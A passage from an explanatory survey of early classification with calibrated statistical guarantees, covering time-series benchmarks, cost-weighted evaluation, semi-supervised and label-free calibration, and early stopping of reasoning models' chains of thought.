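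They also found that many test sequences contain information from the future, because whoever prepared the data had rescaled each one to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which requires the complete sequence. When Wu and colleagues shifted the GunPoint sequences by about as much as tilting the camera 1.9 degrees would, the accuracy of six algorithms fell from 87–95% to 59–71%. In most GunPoint recordings, the hand also rests for the last second or two, so a method can skip this part without any skill in early classification.

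A statistical guarantee addresses part of this criticism. If the calibration set contains "catalog" as well as "cat", a rule that stops too soon will produce losses, and calibration will raise the threshold. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021) made a similar point in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, their reply to Wu and colleagues. They argued that a system that learns from ambiguous examples will wait when it encounters one. Calibration adds a proven limit on the remaining errors.

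The guarantee holds only for sequences from the same distribution as the calibration set. It does not apply to ordinary speech if that set contains only separate recordings of "cat" and "dog", or to a live signal if the calibration sequences were rescaled using their later values. Padding at the end of a sequence does not affect the guarantee, but it exaggerates how much stopping early saves. The reading task avoids the problem of boundaries because a document has a clear beginning and end.

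In *Early Classification of Time Series*, a survey and benchmark, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024; final version 2025) found less harm from rescaling. They trained and tested nine methods on original and rescaled versions of 35 datasets, and only one method had a lower average cost on the rescaled data. This suggests that the methods gained little from the leaked information. It does not contradict the GunPoint result, because Wu and colleagues trained a system on rescaled data and tested it on data that had not been rescaled. Renault and colleagues list Crop, one of the datasets that Ringel and colleagues used, among those without this rescaling.

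Wu and colleagues also asked for public data from a real problem in which early classification would be useful. *Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends* (Hossain and Gani, 2026) comes closer to this, with satellite records of 1,000 meltwater lakes in Greenland. Hossain and Gani classified how each lake would end the season, using only observations available by a given date. By 15 July they could identify rapid drainage to their chosen standard, 92 days before a classifier that needs the full season could run. For lakes that refreeze, the lead was only 30 days.

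These differences between classes matter because Ringel and colleagues limit the accuracy gap only across all classes together. If a class makes up 5% of the sequences, early stopping could make every correct label in that class wrong and add only 5 points to the gap. The lakes also show how the distribution can change, since the order in which the outcomes became recognisable did not hold for machine-labelled lakes from another season.

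### Measuring the cost of errors and delay

In their reply, Achenchabe and colleagues rejected the share of the sequence read as a measure of success. What counts, in their view, is the combined cost of errors and delay. If waiting is cheap, a good system should wait. Renault and colleagues adopt the same measure. In their standard setting it is

average cost = w × error rate + (1 − w) × average normalised halt time

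where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to errors. They gave all methods the same underlying classifier, so that only the stopping rules differed, and compared them on 77 UCR datasets. Four methods clearly did best, including a simple baseline that stops when the highest label probability passes a fixed threshold. This is the same kind of stopping rule as in the marginal method, except that Renault and colleagues chose the threshold to minimise the average cost. They also found that always stopping at once or always reading to the end beat most of the published methods at many values of w.

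In a second setting, the benchmark penalized a missed anomaly 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the penalty for delay grew exponentially. The simple threshold still did well but was no longer among the best. ECONOMY, which estimates future penalties before deciding whether to wait, performed best overall. Renault and colleagues describe the method of Ringel and colleagues in their survey but did not include it in the benchmark, so there is no direct comparison between it and the leading methods.

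Their measure, which weighs errors against delay, can still be applied to the published averages for the five signal datasets (lower is better). With equal weights (w = 0.5), the conditional method scores better than the marginal one on three of them: Crop (0.40 against 0.49), the movement data (0.08 against 0.12) and, by a small margin, Tiselac. The marginal method scores better on ElectricDevices and PenDigits. If errors matter much more than delay (w = 0.9), the conditional method scores better on all five, but on PenDigits reading every sequence to the end scores about the same, so a rule can satisfy its guarantee and still bring no benefit to a user with those priorities.

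Papers still differ in how they evaluate early classification. *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) uses the weighted average cost and studies what happens when costs change after deployment. *FETERS* (2026), a method for learning from few examples, still relies on 69 UCR datasets and reports accuracy, the share of the sequence read, and a score that combines the two with fixed weights. The average cost requires a user to assign a cost to delay, which may be difficult. Calibration with α and δ avoids this, but the user must decide how many additional errors are acceptable before knowing how much time accepting them will save.

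## The same calibration with few labels, and for models that reason at length

The conditional guarantee is hardest to certify at the earliest timesteps, because few labelled sequences have halted by then. Unlabelled sequences are usually easier to collect. In their December 2024 follow-up, revised in July 2025, Einbinder and colleagues showed how calibration can use unlabelled sequences and keep the same guarantee.

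### Adding unlabelled data

A model supplies the missing labels. For each sequence, let L be the loss computed with the true label and M the loss computed with the machine label. Suppose that n sequences have true labels and a much larger number, N, do not. The estimated risk is

estimated risk = (average of M over the N unlabelled sequences) + (average of L − M over the n labelled ones)

The first average is precise because N is large, but it is biased if the machine labels are wrong. The second corrects the bias using sequences for which both labels are known. If M averages 8% on the unlabelled sequences, and on the labelled ones L averages 9% and M averages 7%, the estimate is 8 + 9 − 7 = 10%. M has the same expected value in both groups and cancels out, so the estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are poor.

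Poor machine labels make the estimate noisier. Its variance is Var(M)/N + Var(L − M)/n, compared with Var(L)/n when using only the labelled sequences. With a large N, the unlabelled data help if L − M varies less than L, which is the case when most machine labels are right.

Calibration needs an upper bound on the risk as well as an estimate. The exact binomial bound works well with few labels, but it requires values of 0 or 1, and L − M can also be −1. Einbinder and colleagues therefore replace −1 with 0. This can only raise the estimate, so the bound remains valid. They then compute a binomial bound for each average, with failure probabilities δ₁ and δ₂ that add up to δ, and accept a rule if the bounds sum to less than α. The labelled part gets most of δ because it has far fewer sequences.

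A general version keeps the −1s. It combines each labelled sequence with its own block of unlabelled ones and bounds the average of the resulting numbers, which lie between −1 and 2. It doesn't need to split δ, but the wider range makes the bound loose when there are few labels.

### The film-review test

Einbinder and colleagues tried both versions on film reviews from IMDb. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, classified the reviews as positive or negative with about 93% accuracy. The calibration followed the two-stage procedure for the conditional guarantee, with α at 10% and δ at 1%. Stage 2 also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

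With 300 labelled reviews, 150 for each stage, the clipped version stopped earlier at most timesteps than calibration on labels alone, and the general version never stopped early. With 4,000 labels, the general version stopped earlier than labels alone, but the clipped version no longer did. A variant based on a normal approximation stopped earliest with 300 labels. Every version kept the gap within the limit on the reviews, but the normal approximation's guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. In a separate image-classification test with 130 labels, that variant missed its target in 18% of runs, more than the 10% that δ allowed.

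The machine labels came from the same model that classified the reviews. If they are its full-length predictions, M is 1 exactly when the early and full-length predictions differ. The true loss L also requires them to differ, so L is never larger than M, and the clipped correction is zero for every review. The labelled reviews in Stage 2 then add only the uncertainty of a small sample. Even when 150 reviews all have a correction of zero, the binomial bound on the correction is 3.1%.

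### Calibrating without labels

One can therefore leave the true labels out altogether. An accuracy-gap loss can occur only where the early and full-length predictions differ, so

accuracy gap ≤ share of sequences whose early and full-length predictions differ

The same inequality holds among the sequences halted by any time t. A user can run either calibration procedure counting disagreements instead of losses, and the resulting rule meets the same guarantee on the accuracy gap.

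With 150 labelled film reviews, the binomial test accepts an observed gap of up to 4.0% once all of them have halted. The clipped version accepts a disagreement of up to about 6.6%, and counting disagreements alone, on the 50,000 unlabelled reviews, would raise this limit to about 9.7%. With 2,000 labelled reviews in Stage 2, the test on labels alone accepts a gap of up to about 8.4% and the clipped version a disagreement of up to about 9.4%. These limits are closer together, which helps to explain why the advantage disappeared.

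The drawback is that disagreement includes harmless changes, where the early prediction corrects an error or replaces one wrong label with another. These can occur only where the full-length prediction is wrong, so disagreement exceeds the accuracy gap by at most the full-length error rate. On PenDigits, the marginal method's published averages imply disagreement between 8.3% and 9.1% for a gap of 8.0%. On Tiselac, where early stopping corrected many errors, disagreement was at least 12.7% for a gap of 9.3%. Einbinder and colleagues' general version can subtract the harmless changes, but it needs enough true labels to estimate how common they are.

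In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) control disagreement, which they call consistency risk, for networks that can stop at an intermediate layer. They also extend it to the predicted probabilities, for users who rely on the network's confidence. When true labels are available, they can instead limit the performance gap, which for classification errors is the drop in accuracy. In the earlier example, with 50 new errors and 30 corrections in 1,000 sequences, the accuracy drop is 2%, while disagreement is at least 8%.

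They use one threshold for all layers, and their guarantees are marginal. The stronger guarantee holds with high probability, while the weaker one limits the risk only on average over possible calibration sets. The proofs of both assume that the network's performance improves, on average, from each exit to the next. Einbinder and colleagues later proved that the high-probability bound holds without this assumption if the user tests the thresholds in an order fixed beforehand.

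### A chain of thought as the sequence

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. Whoever runs the model pays for every token (word fragment) of the chain, including those it generates after it has reached the right answer.

The reasoning chain replaces the time series. At chosen points, the software ends a copy of the chain and has the model answer immediately. This provisional answer is the early prediction, and the answer after the complete chain is the full-length prediction. The confidence score may be the probability of the provisional answer, the number of times in a row the model has given it, or the output of a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

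Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give the example of two people whose ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162. The question is how old the elder will be in ten years. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, used 1,060 tokens to reach the correct answer, 109. Its provisional answer was 99, the elder's present age, at the start, 112 after 256 tokens, and 109 from 512 tokens on. Stopping at 256 tokens would cause a loss, while stopping at 512 would save about half the tokens.

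### Stopping when the model is unlikely to succeed

A rule that stops only at high confidence saves little computation on questions the model cannot solve, because the model's confidence may never reach the threshold. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a lower threshold. The model gives its current answer if confidence reaches the upper threshold and gives up if confidence falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the chain of reasoning grows, so confidence has to keep increasing for the model to continue. Wang and colleagues cite Ringel and colleagues as earlier work on risk control for early exits, but name the work of Jazbec and colleagues as their main inspiration.

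Each threshold has its own loss. For the upper one, the loss is 1 if the model stops there with a wrong answer, even if it would also have been wrong after the full chain. For the lower one, the loss is the share of steps, from the stop to the end of the budget, at which the answer would have been correct. The table compares the upper-threshold loss with the other measures when a chain stops early:

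| Full-length answer | Early answer | Accuracy-gap loss | Performance gap | Disagreement | Upper-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both bounds are marginal. Wang and colleagues assume the risks change in only one direction as the thresholds change, and calibrate the thresholds one after the other. The lower threshold can then undermine the bound on wrong answers if it removes a larger share of the correct answers than the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also describe a correction to δ for the number of candidates, but they did not apply it when they searched over several confidence scores and many thresholds.

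They tested the method on four models with questions in mathematics, science and visual reasoning. They randomly split 1,011 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 40 times, calibrating on 50 problems each time. The risk on the test problems stayed below the target, whereas thresholds chosen without allowing for the small sample often led to a risk above it.

That allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With 50 problems and δ at 5%, it is 17 percentage points, so no threshold can pass at a 10% target, even if calibration produces no errors. The exact binomial test, which is valid for the upper-threshold loss, could certify a target as low as 5.8% with the same 50 problems and no errors.

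Wang and colleagues report the savings as curves and give no overall figure. When solvable questions outnumbered unsolvable ones three to one, the upper threshold alone achieved most of the savings. When at least half were unsolvable, adding the lower threshold clearly reduced token use at similar accuracy.

### Calibrating a probe

*Thought Calibration* (2025), by Menghua Wu, Cai Zhou, Stephen Bates and Tommi Jaakkola, had already applied Learn then Test to reasoning. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a linear probe predicts whether the current answer matches the model's final answer, and calibration sets the threshold at which the chain stops. With this target, the method needs no true labels and gives a marginal bound on disagreement with the final answer.

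Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, let the probe adapt while the model reasons. Whenever the chain continues past a step, the procedure treats that step as an example of "not yet correct" and adjusts the probe's weights slightly. Training sets the starting weights so that these adjustments are useful. Learn then Test calibrates the whole procedure, including the adjustments, again with a marginal bound.

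In the version trained on true labels, a loss occurs when the chain stops before the model first reaches a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues calculate the error rate only on problems that the model solves at some point. With α at 10% and δ at 5%, the adaptive probe saved 47.5% of the reasoning steps on problems like those used in calibration, compared with 38.0% for a fixed probe of the kind used in *Thought Calibration*. The label-free versions of these probes saved 40.7% and 34.5%, respectively.

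The two probes trained on true labels had test error rates of 11.0% and 10.5%, slightly above the 10% limit. Chance could explain an excess of this size if the true rate were 10%, but calibration should have left a larger margin below the limit, because with 1,000 calibration problems the binomial test accepts an observed rate of at most 8.4%.

### Is it worth watching the chain?

The simplest alternative is to cut off every chain after the same number of tokens. Dong and colleagues compared this fixed budget with a learned rule that uses the provisional answers at up to 14 points. They calibrated both to satisfy the same marginal bound, with α and δ at 5%, using fixed sequence testing and the exact binomial test. Their loss is identical to the accuracy-gap loss.

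Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of the tokens, compared with 20.5% for the fixed budget, but individual results varied widely. With Qwen3-32B, the learned rule saved more than the fixed budget on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems (50.6% versus 33.6%), but less on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects (19.2% versus 33.4%).

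The definition of the loss explains much of the reversal. If the model is wrong after full reasoning, cutting the chain short cannot cause an accuracy-gap loss. Such questions made up 18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro, depending on the model, and a fixed budget shortens every long chain among them without adding to this loss. A rule trained to recognise correct answers tends to let these chains continue. Dong and colleagues therefore trained their rule to predict whether stopping would cause a loss, which narrowed its deficit on MMLU-Pro from 11–23 percentage points to 4–14. Stopping early on these questions saves computation, but the user still receives a wrong answer. A lower threshold would at least allow the model to decline to answer.

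Examining provisional answers also takes computation. In a test with software that reused the chain's stored computations, response time fell in proportion to the tokens generated. When a service had to resend the chain for each provisional answer, at a quarter of the price of generated tokens, the fixed budget was better in all 15 combinations. Dong and colleagues recommend using calibration data to choose between the fixed budget and examining provisional answers. With δ divided equally between the two, this saved 23.7% on average when stored computations were free to reuse.

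None of these methods for reasoning models limits the gap separately among the questions halted by each time t. The two-stage procedure could do so with the same loss if it treated each point where the software requests an answer as a timestep.

### When future data differ from the calibration set

All the guarantees assume that calibration examples and future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, point out that most early-classification methods make a similar assumption, which often fails in practice. For example, what counts as toxic content on social media can change during an election.

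The mix of inputs can also change while the correct labels stay the same. Suppose a rule has an accuracy gap of 2% on easy documents and 20% on hard ones. If a third of the documents are hard, the overall gap is 8%. If that share rises to 60%, the overall gap becomes 12.8%, which exceeds a 10% limit even though the gap on each kind of document hasn't changed. Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues respond to such changes by updating the classifier and the stopping rule together to reduce the combined penalty for errors and delay, but this doesn't bound the accuracy gap.

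The evidence is mixed on whether calibrated rules for reasoning models transfer to new benchmarks. Dong and colleagues moved rules from one benchmark to another and found that the loss exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the loss under the target in every pair. Zhou and colleagues' adaptive probe saved up to 67.0% of the steps on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, with an error rate of 2.1%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, error rates ranged from 21% to 33% against a target of 10%, so adapting the probe did not make the guarantee transferable.

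Wang and colleagues found that their bounds still held when they calibrated on AIME and tested on GPQA, or the reverse, perhaps because the large allowance for sampling error also covered the difference between the datasets. Moving from short chains to long ones caused more trouble, especially for the lower threshold, whose shape depends on the expected length.

Recalibrating for a new task is easier when the rule limits disagreement between early and final answers, because this requires no labels. An operator can run full reasoning on a sample of questions from the task and compare the early answers with the final ones. With α and δ at 5%, 59 questions are enough to certify a rule if none of the answers differ.

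### Stopping without calibration

In October 2026, Lee, Han and Kim argued in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* that calibration is a poor fit for systems that change often. A guarantee for one combination of model, task and token budget does not carry over to another, and a separate calibration set for each combination may be unavailable or too small for a strict target.

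Their alternative uses only the chain in progress. It tracks a signal such as stability, the number of consecutive chunks of reasoning that led to the same provisional answer, capped at 8 and divided by 8. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, at each chunk, that the signal will exceed its own slow-moving average. The wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × evidence)

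The evidence is the signal minus its average. The stake is at most one half and depends only on earlier chunks. The model stops and answers when the wealth reaches 1/a, where a is the chosen level. For a = 10%, the wealth must reach 10, which takes at least seven chunks. A second gambler bets that the signal will fall, and the model gives up if this gambler's wealth reaches its limit first.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, provides the guarantee. If the evidence has an expected value of zero or less at every chunk, given what came before, then the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/a is at most a. The bound holds however often the software checks the wealth, and it needs no calibration set.

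The bound limits false alarms about the signal, not wrong answers. If a model settles on a wrong answer and repeats it, stability really rises, so the condition for Ville's inequality fails and the bound doesn't cover the resulting error. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding a calibration step where an application needs a strict limit on errors. Lowering the level a reduced wrong early answers in their tests, but setting it to 10% does not mean the error rate will be 10%.

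They compared their method with *Conformal Thinking* on 12 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. With at most half the tokens and both kinds of stopping allowed, their method averaged 57.4% accuracy, against 44.1% for the best version of *Conformal Thinking*. Without the option to give up, the figures were 56.7% and 54.5%. Full reasoning reached 72.6%. *Conformal Thinking* had only 50 calibration problems in each case, so few that its allowance for sampling error ruled out strict targets. The comparison therefore does not show how the methods would rank with a larger calibration set.
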